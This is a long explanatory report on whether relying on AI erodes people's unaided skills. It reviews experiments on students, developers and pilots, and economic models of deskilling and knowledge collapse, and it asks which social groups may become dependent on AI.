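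In some cases people gain no lasting skill from using AI but lose none either. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants access to ChatGPT and trained them to use it for data-science tasks outside their expertise. The 573 participants did better with ChatGPT than without it, but the researchers found no evidence that those who had used it could answer technical questions better on their own, so the consultants depended on it for tasks they previously could not do.

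### How people used it

Learning seems to depend heavily on whether people still do the thinking. In the second fractions experiment by Liu, Christian and colleagues, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the developers who asked for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who delegated the coding. At Middlebury, students who used AI as a tutor still scored higher a week later, but those who had it write for them no longer did. Among the Chinese students, AI users who kept spending about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

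In most of these comparisons, people chose how to use AI, so differences in their results may reflect the people more than the method. In the fractions experiment, some people had the AI assistant but never used it, so their practice was almost the same as that of people who had no AI. They later solved 89% of the problems, against 77% for the group without AI. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, though the pretest found no significant difference. The groups are also small. Shen and Tamkin sorted 26 developers into six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning, so each pattern had only about four people on average.

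The Turkish trial is better evidence, because the researchers decided who got solutions and who got hints. It shows that withholding answers can prevent harm. In Maryland, grades fell even though instructors could set the AI tutor to tutor students instead of answering directly. Almost three-quarters of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and under 1% asked for feedback on their own work. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts a college study that had similar results with another by the same researcher, in which a little AI maths practice may have helped struggling middle-school students.

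In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked for help more often when each request cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. How much reasoning they did themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they asked. A subsidy that makes AI cheaper could therefore speed up the loss of skill, unless the product also gets people to try first. An AI tutor can do that by delaying its help or giving part of a hint, though a student who just wants the answer will probably open a different chatbot.

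### Do the lost skills matter?

People often lose skills without much harm. Few office workers can still take shorthand, and hardly anyone misses it. The same may be true of many skills that AI can replace. If a tool is cheap, reliable and nearly always at hand, the time needed to keep up the old skill might be better spent on something else.

Calculators are the usual example of a tool that could weaken people's skills. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies of calculators in schools. In most grades, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching ended up slightly better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hinder basic skills. Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies in 2003 and found that calculators did not hold back students' mathematical skills, even when students were tested without them.

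These calculator results are good evidence against the idea that any tool that does part of the work weakens the person using it. But they support a narrower claim about AI than people sometimes suggest. The students were still learning arithmetic by hand, so the studies don't show what happens when that teaching stops. A calculator also leaves the student to work out which sum to do, while a chatbot will do the whole problem. The hinting tutor in Turkey, which did no harm, is perhaps more like a calculator than the ordinary chatbot is.

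Autopilots are a harder test, because the skill matters most on the rare occasions when the automation fails. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these tasks.

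Manual skills can also fade. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann had 126 pilots fly a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total experience did. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were at a disadvantage.

The US Federal Aviation Administration responded to such concerns in 2013 by encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that the regulator did so without measuring the practice. Aviation is therefore a useful model for the rule, but it doesn't show how much practice is enough.

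Reading X-rays, writing and programming are much more like the thinking part of a pilot's job than the handling of the controls, which is a reason to take the risk from AI more seriously than the risk from calculators. A skill may also matter even if the tool never fails. Liu, Christian and colleagues argue that children need fractions to learn algebra, and the developers who could not find errors in code would struggle to supervise an AI that writes it. Forgetting one routine step may matter very little for an experienced accountant, as long as someone in the firm remembers it.

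### How long losses last, and for whom

None of the experiments shows how long the effects of AI last once people stop using it. Contractor and Reyes found that students' gain had roughly halved after a week. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks after an AI-assisted lesson and found that lasting gains depended on how later practice was organised. The Chinese study lasted much longer, but the students kept using AI throughout, so it measures the effects of continued use rather than recovery afterwards. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that none of the main studies can replace a delayed test of whether people can check an answer by themselves.

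The Norwegian colonoscopy results are consistent with practice restoring a lost skill, if any skill was lost. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as in principle the easiest of the harms to fix, because doctors can resume the practice that AI displaced. It should also be the easiest to notice, since a doctor who was once good will have records of her earlier performance to compare with. Someone who never learned the skill has no such records, and the training she missed may no longer exist if teachers have stopped giving it.

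*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* proposes a better study, which would give a tool to teams in random order until all of them have it, and track both their practice and their unaided performance. Outages alone can't show whether people have lost skill, because a system may fail on the same days that the work is unusually hard. An employer already introducing AI in stages could run such a study at fairly low cost, though it would need to set aside some staff time for tests without the tool.

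The evidence on who loses most is patchy. At Maryland, the estimated fall in grades was more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university, but in the business-problem experiment, adults with less education were the ones who gained. In China, the losses were especially large among younger students, boys and high achievers. Contractor and Reyes mention a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. These results could all be right, because a weak student with a homework deadline may use AI quite differently from an adult with a new kind of problem.

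Fesler and colleagues describe the effect of AI on educational inequality as largely unexamined. Researchers have studied the role of where students live even less. The Chinese data come from a single county and the Maryland data from a single university, so neither can show whether a rural student with one overstretched teacher loses more from AI than a city student with several good ones. The rural student might gain more if she would otherwise have no help.

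## Economic models of dependence on AI

The experiments on skill lasted between a few minutes and a few years, but a population would take decades to divide by skill. Economists and engineers have modeled what might happen over that period. These models can't give the size of an effect until somebody measures their parameters, but they can show which assumptions lead to which outcome.

### A worked illustration

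The equation below is invented to show the basic mechanism and does not come from a study. A group gives a share *a* of its tasks to AI and does the rest by hand. Its skill *s* runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full) and changes each period as follows:

change in s = g(1 − a)(1 − s) − d·a·s

The first term is learning, which is faster when people do more of the tasks themselves and have more left to learn. The second is forgetting, which is faster when AI does more and people have more skill to lose. Skill stops changing when the two terms are equal:

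s = g(1 − a) ÷ (g(1 − a) + d·a)

Suppose skill grows with practice at a rate g of 0.2 and decays with disuse at a rate d of 0.05. A group that gives AI 20% of its tasks settles at a skill of about 0.94, and a group that gives it 80% settles at 0.5. If both groups then lose access to AI, the first is already above 0.9, while the second needs a little over seven periods to reach that level.

If the second group started with full skill, it would lose only 4 points in the first period and take about eight periods to lose half of what it eventually loses. A short experiment could therefore find almost no loss even if a large one would follow.

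This equation treats the share given to AI as fixed, but in practice people and their employers choose it. It also leaves out how one person's learning helps others. Four models from 2026 add some of these features.

### Learning that builds on existing skill

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) use nearly the same equation but assume that people learn faster when they already know more. A nurse who can pick out the heart and ribs on an X-ray learns more from the next image than one who sees only grey shapes. They multiply the learning term by s + 0.01, where the 0.01 represents what training can teach someone who starts from nothing.

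This small change matters a great deal to heavy users. Here are the results of adding it to the worked illustration, with g and d as before:

| Share given to AI | Learning rule | Skill settles at | Periods to reach 0.9 without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Same speed at any skill | 0.94 | 0 |
| 20% | Faster with more skill | 0.94 | 0 |
| 80% | Same speed at any skill | 0.50 | 7 |
| 80% | Faster with more skill | 0.10 | 22 |

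Park and colleagues also let the share of work given to AI vary. In their model, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and more still when others around them delegate. As they delegate more, they practise less and lose skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and leads them to delegate even more.

The paper simulates 100 people over 200 periods and varies the AI's ability on a scale where 1 matches a human expert. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when the AI's ability was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at an ability of 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The paper calls 0.85 the critical threshold, which ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 when the other parameters changed.

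It is hard to know what 0.85 means in practice. Park and colleagues estimate an AI's ability by dividing its scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by those of human experts. GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. Today's models would presumably score about 1, and at that level the equations have no stable state in which people keep their skill. Nobody has reported a general collapse in skill. One could still come, since some skills fade slowly, but it seems more likely that exam scores are a poor measure of how much of a job people will hand over.

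The evidence behind the parameters is also thin. Park and colleagues estimate the speed of forgetting from a single result in each of four fields, one of which is the Turkish maths trial. They treat the lower exam scores of students who used the ordinary chatbot as skill forgotten over four sessions, but the students were learning the material and may have learned less of it. The model also fits maths scores from 15 countries well, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation, but countries with more internet use differ in many other ways. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis that follows from the equations.

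Park and colleagues' best-known policy result is that people should do 20% of their tasks without AI. With the AI's ability at 0.90, this raised average skill from 0.159 to 0.305, which they report as 92% more capability. The 92% is the increase over 0.159, and 0.305 is still far below 0.5, the level they treat as resilient. Only a 40% rule raised average skill above that level. The first 10% of practice added about 0.06 to average skill and the third 10% added 0.11, so in this model a very small practice requirement adds the least skill for the time it takes.

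AI failures had a similar effect to a practice rule. Average skill was 0.127 with an AI that never failed and 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time, because the failures forced people to practise.

One objection is that people can spend the time AI saves on learning something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. Total skill rose modestly when AI could do only one of them, but when AI could do both, both skills collapsed however people divided their time. The collapse depends on there being nothing else worth learning, so the finding applies better to an AI that can do everything than to one that reads X-rays.

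### When better AI lowers output

A nurse who stops checking the software's scores is making a choice that may be sensible for her. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models this choice. In the model, output depends on a person's effort plus whatever her skill and the AI contribute together. Each extra unit of effort is equally burdensome but adds less output than the one before, so she works only until more effort isn't worth it. Better AI mostly saves her effort, and at any given level of skill it never lowers her output.

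But in the model, people move up a skill level more often when they work harder, and forgetting moves them down at a constant rate. Better AI reduces effort and so shifts people towards the lower levels, and total output can fall even though output per person rises at every level. Suppose a hospital group has equal numbers of strong readers, who each handle 100 X-rays a day, and weak ones, who handle 60. Better software raises these figures to 105 and 66, but over the years the share of strong readers falls to a fifth. The average then drops from 80 to about 74. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

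Output falls in this way only if skill is more sensitive to AI than output is and people forget quickly. Aouad and colleagues therefore expect the problem more with new or advanced skills than with basic ones. In the version with two skill levels, output rises as AI improves, then falls, then rises again once AI is good enough that nobody needs to make an effort. By then, people have little skill left to rely on during an outage.

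Unreliable AI can lower output even if workers keep all their skills. Suppose a finished task is worth 1 to a worker, and doing it by hand takes effort equivalent to a loss of 0.3. The AI either completes the task or fails, and she must choose whether to do it herself before she knows which. If the AI works 60% of the time, relying on it gives her 0.6 on average and doing the task herself gives her 0.7, so she does every task herself. If the AI improves to 80%, relying on it gives her 0.8, so she relies on it and one task in five goes undone. She is better off, but people who needed the unfinished work, such as patients whose X-rays went unread, are worse off.

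This problem disappears if she can see whether the AI has failed before she decides how much to do. Software that makes its failures obvious could therefore be worth more than software that fails slightly less often.

Differences in the ability to spot AI failures can also split a population by skill. In the same example, with an AI that works 80% of the time, suppose a skilled reader can tell when it has failed and an unskilled one can't. The skilled reader steps in for the failures and so keeps practising, while the unskilled reader relies on the AI throughout and never improves. Aouad and colleagues show that the population can end up bunched at high and low skill, with few people in between, even though everyone has the same AI. This never happens if everyone is equally good at checking.

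That result is probably the most relevant to division, because it doesn't need uneven access. However, the proof shows only that some combinations of skill levels and forgetting speed produce two groups, not that such combinations are common, and it uses a very simple rule for output.

### Why an employer may let the fallback go

Workers often don't decide how much practice they get. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), *Managing the Human Fallback*, a firm decides how much work to route through a worker who is not as good as the AI. Involving her lowers output now but builds skill that the firm can use later if the AI fails. The two-period model separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions).

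A firm whose workers can't leave aims to keep their skill at a target level. Workers' own skill matters only when the AI fails, so the target depends on how often the AI is likely to fail, not on how capable it is. The firm therefore wants its workers to keep less skill when the AI is more reliable.

Meanwhile it takes more practice to keep it. In this model workers learn partly by handling the AI's failures, so a system that rarely fails gives them little to learn from. The share of work that must go through a worker to stop her skill declining is:

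e ÷ (l × failure rate + e)

Here *e* is the speed at which skill erodes and *l* is the speed at which people learn. In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3 and *l* is 0.5. To keep her skill steady, the worker must then be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% if it fails 10% of the time, and 98% if it fails 1% of the time. A firm with very reliable AI would have to give up most of the AI's benefit to maintain her skill.

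Letting workers lose a skill may be the right decision for the firm, but perhaps not for everyone else. The model includes the firm's profit but not the harm to a town whose only clinic can't read X-rays for a day.

Firms also have less reason to keep workers in practice when those workers can change jobs. Suppose keeping a nurse in practice costs Easton $10,000 a year and having her as a fallback is worth $15,000. If there is an even chance that she will move to another employer, the expected benefit to Easton is $7,500, which is less than the cost. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about training in 1962. Singh and colleagues find that the argument holds when workers care little about how much a job teaches them. Firms then invest no more, and usually less, than they would if workers couldn't leave.

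If workers care a lot about learning, firms may offer practice to attract them, and will favour skilled workers who are already close to the AI's level. The least skilled workers may then get little practice, although they would get the most if nobody could leave the firm. Two identical firms can also behave differently. In one example, one firm trains its workers fully and the other trains nobody, and the second earns about 4% more per worker because it can hire people the first has trained.

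Some of the model's assumptions look wrong. It assumes that a worker who is at least as good as the AI never loses skill, however little she practises, which seems to conflict with the evidence on the Polish endoscopists. It also assumes that workers below the AI's level lose skill faster the further behind they are, although they have less skill to lose. The argument about job changes would probably still hold under a more realistic assumption about skill loss, because it depends mainly on workers taking their skills with them. The claims about which workers get the most practice are less likely to hold.

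### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents the most widely discussed of the four models, which concerns knowledge that everyone shares. The paper received extra attention because Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics for work on institutions.

In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how tuberculosis looks on an X-ray, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what this patient's X-ray shows. Knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge. When a doctor works hard on a case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what her community knows. She is rewarded only for helping the patient, so she ignores the benefit to everyone else.

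AI gives advice about the case. The doctor then has less reason to work hard, and the community learns less. General knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change, so it shrinks unless people keep adding to it. If X is the stock of general knowledge, C is what people add in a period and V is how much the world changes, next period's stock is:

1 ÷ (1 ÷ (X + C) + V)

Suppose V is 0.5 and people add 1 each period. A stock of 1 then stays at 1, because 1 ÷ (1/(1 + 1) + 0.5) = 1. If AI halves what people add and nothing else changes, the stock falls by about 22% and settles at about 0.78.

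A collapse requires a further feedback loop. As general knowledge shrinks, studying a case becomes less useful, so people make less effort, which shrinks general knowledge again. Whether general knowledge falls to zero depends on the *elasticity* of effort, the percentage change in effort for a 1% change in its payoff.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the critical elasticity is 4. When knowledge is very low, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. At an elasticity of 2, people's effort only halves, so knowledge recovers. At an elasticity of 6, their effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

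Above 4, a community can end up with either a lot of general knowledge or none, depending on how much it starts with. More accurate AI raises the starting level needed to avoid ending up with none, and beyond some accuracy every community ends up with none. Below 4, a community keeps some general knowledge wherever it starts, but more accurate AI still reduces the amount, which approaches zero as the AI's advice becomes perfect.

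People's welfare therefore rises with the AI's accuracy at first and later falls. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random errors to the AI's advice to keep its accuracy at the level that maximizes welfare. If knowledge is already low, the regulator would withhold all advice until people had rebuilt their knowledge. The other remedy is wider sharing of what people learn, which always helps in the model.

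### Objections to the collapse model

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, criticize the model because its AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists a great deal of new general knowledge, and AI now does the same in other sciences. AI can also help a doctor write up an unusual case that she would otherwise not have shared.

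Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this. In one extension of their model, AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, so the stock never reaches zero. More accurate AI advice still lowers the stock, but only because they hold AI's contribution constant. If the progress that improves AI's advice also increases its contribution, general knowledge could rise.

The assumption that advice is useless without general knowledge seems even more doubtful. Tuberculosis software already combines general knowledge of the disease with the patient's image, and a nurse who knows very little about X-rays can act on its score, as WHO's guidance allows. If AI supplies both the general knowledge and the knowledge of the particular case, a community could lose its own knowledge and still make good decisions while the service works. The dangers would then be outages and advice that nobody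 can check, and the model includes neither.

Another weak point is how strongly effort responds to its payoff. Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers keep learning because of licences, liability and reputation, whatever AI can do. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that medical training requirements make effort less responsive, but they don't estimate the elasticity in any field. An elasticity above 4 would be high. At 5, a 10% fall in the payoff would cut effort by about 41%. Estimates of how much working hours respond to pay are mostly below 1. Learning may respond more than hours do, especially where nobody checks it, but on these grounds a general collapse looks unlikely, and a collapse in a few unregulated fields is more plausible.

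The proposed cap on accuracy is probably the paper's worst practical advice. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that imposed a cap alone would lose business to others. Kallel and El Louadi also say accuracy is hard to define and check, though they think individual professions could set limits. A cap would do the most harm in places like Weston without a reader, where less accurate software would just mean more missed cases. The model leaves this harm out because it assumes everyone can learn to do the task.

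Kallel and El Louadi prefer the other remedy, which is to improve how people share what they learn. Governments could fund open databases, professional bodies and universities to collect and check knowledge, and AI companies could give free access to people who contribute corrections. A country can do this alone, and it is worth doing even if the collapse never happens.

### If some people keep practising

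Everyone in the collapse model is alike, so when AI weakens the reason to learn, everyone learns less at the same time. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that real populations include older experts who teach and maintain standards for other reasons. Even a small group of them would keep knowledge from getting stuck at zero, because they would always be adding some.

In the earlier illustration, if one person in ten keeps adding as much as before and everyone else stops, the stock of general knowledge settles at 0.4 instead of falling to zero. This suggests that a tenth of the contributors could sustain two-fifths of the knowledge, partly because a smaller stock loses less as the world changes.

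Park and colleagues modelled the loss of skill both with equations that treat everyone as alike and with a simulation of varied individuals. The equations predicted 46% to 152% more loss than the simulation, in which people who adopted little AI kept their skill and so raised the average. But a higher average doesn't help a clinic where nobody can read an X-ray without AI, unless the clinic can reach enough people who have kept the skill to do the work or teach it.

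Leaving poor areas without AI wouldn't preserve a reserve of experts there, because the people excluded have no such skills to maintain. Knowledge also doesn't always spread between groups. Acemoglu and colleagues divide the population in their model into "islands" that share knowledge only internally. An island without AI could keep its knowledge while a neighbouring island lost all of its own, and neither would affect the other.

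Robbins proposes paid senior roles in which experienced people audit and correct AI systems, which would help keep their knowledge in use. But there could still be nobody to succeed them if beginners never learn the skills (never-skilling), so a policy for keeping some people in practice would need to include beginners.

### Predictions that could be tested

The collapse model implies that people will share less of what they learn in fields where AI is accurate and nobody requires them to keep learning. Programming provides some evidence of this. Activity on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may be learning less, or they may now be working things out in private chats.

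Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams or firms that get AI at different times and measuring their public contributions, such as documentation and shared solutions. Researchers would need to separate people who contribute less from people who stop altogether, and to check whether the discussion has moved elsewhere. This would show how effort responds to AI. To estimate the elasticity with the threshold of 4, researchers would also need to know how much AI had reduced the payoff from effort.

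Kallel and El Louadi also predict, from their simplified version of the model, that AI's advice will eventually get worse as shared knowledge declines. In the original model, the advice stays accurate but people lose the ability to use it, so evidence that AI keeps improving wouldn't refute the original model.

The enrichment paradox predicts more specifically that skill will hold up and then drop suddenly as AI improves, and that it will barely recover when people lose the AI. Researchers could check this by testing the same people unaided every few months, before and after a tool is removed. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial, which found no significant loss of skill, is mild evidence against the prediction.

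An employer could test the ideas of Aouad and colleagues fairly cheaply by randomly giving some staff a version of an AI tool that flags its likely failures, then comparing their output and unaided skill with those of other staff a year later. If their model is right, the staff with the warnings should do better on both, and weaker staff should gain most because they can't spot the failures themselves.

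Singh and colleagues predict that firms give the most practice to their weakest workers where people rarely change jobs, and to stronger workers where people change jobs often. Hospitals might be a good place to test this, since a rural hospital may be the only employer of radiographers for miles, while a city has many such employers. Researchers would need records of who handles which images with and without AI, and would have to account for other differences between the hospitals, such as how many specialists they can attract.

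## Which groups would become dependent and which self-reliant

The economic models show how a population could split by skill, but not which people would end up on which side. One natural guess is that people in cities, who use AI most, will forget how to work without it, while people in places that AI reaches late will remember. That guess rests on four premises:

1. People use AI unevenly.
2. Using AI erodes the ability to work without it.
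3. People who don't use AI keep that ability.
4. The difference lasts.

All four are at least partly true, but the claim that non-users keep their skills is much the weakest.

### Uneven use and fading skill

In metropolitan counties, 33% of working-age people use AI, compared with 16% in rural ones. The gap among teachers is smaller. The Learning Agency, an education research firm, surveyed more than 650 educators and found that 50% of urban teachers, 40% of suburban ones and 37% of rural ones often used AI tools in class (CSBA, *Survey finds AI tools not meeting most teachers' needs*).

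Gaps like these can close quickly, though. Among British undergraduates, the share who use AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 95% in 2026, according to annual surveys cited in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026). If everyone followed them, no non-users would be left to keep the skill, and any division would be between people who rely on AI heavily and people who don't. Undergraduates are young and online and have essays to write, so roofers will probably adopt AI more slowly, if at all. Uneven use will probably last long enough to matter, but the groups that use AI most may change.

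Experiments found that people clearly lost skills when they let AI do the thinking, but lost little or even improved when they did not. The main objection to the claim that AI erodes skill is that earlier tools did not. Calculators did not leave students worse at arithmetic, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds the older example of writing. Plato criticised writing for encouraging people to stop using their memories, but hardly anyone now thinks that literacy made people stupider. However, writing and calculators take over only part of a task.

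How much work people hand over to AI therefore matters more than whether they use it. The Argentine experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* divided the participants who had an AI assistant by how heavily they used it and how much effort they made. Heavy users gave good answers to the business problem even when they made little effort. On the unaided questions afterwards, they did substantially better only if they had also worked hard on the problem. Participants chose how hard to work, so those who made an effort may have been more able to begin with.

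### Whether non-users have a skill to keep

People who never use AI can't lose skills to it, but they are self-reliant only if they had those skills in the first place. Places without AI often lack specialists, teachers and opportunities to practice too. Radiology is an extreme case, with about 50 times as many radiologists per person in high-income countries as in low-income ones. About 98% of radiologists in high-income countries would have to forget how to read an X-ray before the two groups of countries had the same number per person who could.

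Smaller starting gaps matter too. Suppose 60 of every 100 people in a city can do a task unaided, compared with 30 of every 100 in the countryside, and people with and without the skill are equally likely to use AI. The table shows how many people would still have the skill, depending on how many use AI and how many of those users lose it.

| Share using AI | Users who lose the skill | Skilled people per 100, city | Skilled people per 100, countryside |
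|---|---|---|---|
| City 33%, countryside 16% | Half | 50 | 28 |
| City 33%, countryside 16% | All | 40 | 25 |
| City 90%, countryside 50% | Half | 33 | 23 |
| City 90%, countryside 50% | All | 6 | 15 |

At today's rates of use, the city stays ahead even if every user loses the skill completely, unless it started with less than about 1.25 times as many skilled people per head as the countryside. With much heavier use, as in the last two rows, the countryside overtakes the city once more than about three-quarters of users lose the skill. That is a far larger share than any experiment on adults has found, though it could rise over a generation if children never learn the skill.

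Among people who worked without AI in the Argentine experiment, those with more education outscored those with less by 0.55 standard deviations. Going without AI had not made the less educated group good at the task. If scores follow a bell curve, the average better-educated participant did better than about 71% of the less educated.

Rural American schools have a similar problem. *AI in Rural Schools* (Ham and Holland, 2026) studied 114 teams from 34 states that had applied to an AI programme run by FullScale, an education organisation. In 44% of the applications, teams named staff shortages or staff covering several jobs as a problem they wanted AI to solve. Many hoped AI would give students advanced courses and tutoring that distance and staffing had put out of reach. Schools that apply to an AI programme are keener on AI than most, so the 44% figure doesn't describe rural schools in general.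 Still, where a school wants AI to make up for a missing teacher, its students don't already have the skills that teacher would have taught.

The premise is most plausible for skills that nearly everyone learns, such as writing a letter, doing fractions or keeping simple accounts. Children in a village with a good primary teacher and no AI may write and calculate as well as city children who used chatbots to do their homework, or better if the losses in the Chinese study are nearly as large as they look. The premise also holds for roofing and farm work, but AI does little of that work, so city roofers will keep their skills too.

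Even where non-users keep a skill, it may be worth less to them. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who can pay for the best AI in effect borrow abilities, and can outdo people who spent years acquiring them. The Argentine results fit this argument, since less-educated people with AI scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher than better-educated people without it. A self-reliant bookkeeper may therefore lose clients to one who depends on AI whenever the service is working.

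### Whether the difference lasts

The same competition makes people less likely to stay on their side of the divide. Non-users have a reason to take up AI when their rivals do better with it. Users can also recover lost skills, as the Norwegian endoscopists may have done if they lost any.

The case for a lasting difference is much stronger for beginners, who may find few people left to teach them. Nobody seems to have followed AI users and non-users long enough to see whether a skill gap lasts once the users stop or the non-users start.

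### The four groups

Access to AI and unaided skill can each be present or absent, which gives four groups.

| Access to AI | Unaided skill | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Self-reliant | Experienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial |
| Yes | No | Dependent | Consultants using ChatGPT for data science |
| No | Yes | Self-reliant | An Amish carpenter whose church keeps him offline |
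| No | No | Excluded | A rural student with no physics teacher and no internet at home |

The endoscopists' position may be hard to maintain, because somebody has to pay for practice that the software makes unnecessary on most days.

The consultants show that people who depend on AI need not be poor or badly educated. They remained competent in their own field, so if the service failed, they would lose only the ability to do work outside it.

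An Amish carpenter fits the four premises. He learned his trade from other carpenters and practises it every day. Going without AI is little disadvantage to him at the workbench, though it may be a bigger one in the office.

The student may belong to a small group in the United States. Only 24% of the applications that Ham and Holland studied mentioned internet access or devices, and many of those described equipment the schools had already installed, though several reported that students had no connection at home. The group is far larger in Africa, where most people are offline. Any forecast of who will stay self-reliant has to estimate how many people without AI are like the carpenter and how many are like the student.

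### Two predictions

If all four premises hold, rich cities become dependent because they use AI most, and poor or rural areas stay self-reliant. In a rival prediction, this pattern is nearly reversed because the well-off use AI and also pay for human teaching and practice, while poorer people get AI in place of a professional.

The rival prediction, that poorer groups would become the dependent ones, starts from prices. Suppose a tutor charges $60 for a one-hour session each week. Forty weeks would cost $2,400, which is 8% of the income of a family on $30,000 and just over 1% for a family on $200,000, while a basic chatbot is free to both. The poorer family has good reason to choose the chatbot, since its alternative may be no help at all. Something similar already happens with X-rays. Clinics with no radiologist may rely on software to read them, while rich hospitals use it alongside their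 radiologists.

A technology can start out as a privilege of richer families and later take up more of poorer children's time than richer children's, as screens have. In the 1990s many people worried that poor children would grow up without computers. By 2025, young children in lower-income American homes spent 3 hours 48 minutes a day with screens, against 1 hour 52 minutes in higher-income homes, according to Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two*. Long working hours and expensive childcare may explain much of the gap, and more screen time does not prove harm.

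Teenagers from lower-income households already rely more on chatbots for schoolwork. In a survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025, Pew Research Center's *Demographic differences in how teens use and view AI* found that 20% of those in households earning under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with chatbots' help. The share was similar in households earning up to $75,000, but 7% in those earning more. Black and Hispanic teenagers were also more likely than white teenagers to rely on chatbots this much and to find them very helpful.

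This is the most direct evidence that reliance on AI varies with income. The pattern is reversed among adults, with richer people more likely to use AI. But the survey is over a year old and did not test what anyone could do without AI. "With chatbots' help" could mean copying answers or getting an explanation that nobody at home could give. Heavy users are also a minority in every income group, and Pew Research Center found that 45% of all teenagers had never used a chatbot for schoolwork.

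Education also seems to affect how well people use AI. In Argentina, better-educated participants wrote more detailed requests and organised the work with the assistant somewhat better. But less-educated participants kept part of their gain when they lost the assistant, contrary to the rival prediction.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) compares how people use AI across countries. The study covers 249,834 conversations on the Claude website between 25 April and 9 May. The researchers work at Stanford, but Anthropic supplied the data and ran its own software on it. To protect privacy, an AI model labelled each conversation and the researchers saw only grouped results. One label recorded whether the user mainly copied, reworked, criticised or rejected the answer, or asked for explanations.

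In 72% of conversations a person led the work and Claude assisted, and in 18% Claude did all or nearly all of it. People copied answers in 13% of high-stakes conversations and 21% of trivial ones. Someone who leads the work can still lose practice at drafting contracts, for example, if Claude always writes them and the person only corrects them.

Shao and colleagues compared the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations each, using an index of how ready each government is to use AI for public benefit. Users in countries with a higher index more often tried to understand the answer (a correlation of 0.54) and less often used it directly (−0.46). Claude taught at about the same rate everywhere, so the difference seems to come from what users did with the teaching. Shao and colleagues warn that AI could build skill in some countries and replace judgement in others.

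That would fit the rival prediction, but the evidence for it is weak. The index scores governments, and the study has no data on users' incomes. The index accounts for only 29% of the variation in how often users sought understanding and 21% of the variation in direct use. With 19 countries, the link to direct use is barely statistically significant.

People in different countries may also bring different work to Claude. Claude did nearly everything in 59% of conversations about slide decks and only 5% of those about personal medical advice, so a country whose users make more slides would probably look more dependent. The labels are uncertain too. The researchers checked each one on ten conversations, and the model's answers matched theirs 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until all ten matched. Checking the final instructions on new conversations would have been a better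 test.

Some rich parents already pay for schools that keep technology out. The Waldorf School of the Peninsula, a private school in Silicon Valley that avoids computers in the early grades, became well known in 2011 because so many of its parents worked for technology companies. But one school is weak evidence about rich parents in general, and less expensive schools limit AI too. Among Ham and Holland's rural applicants, only 24% were piloting AI tools for students to use directly, and one district leader described opening access carefully. Students at a strict school may also use AI heavily on their phones at home.

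For American schoolwork, the rival prediction looks better supported. The prediction that cities will become dependent matches who uses AI fairly well, but not who relies on it. Neither prediction fits all the results on skill, because the Chinese and Maryland studies found different groups of students losing the most skill.

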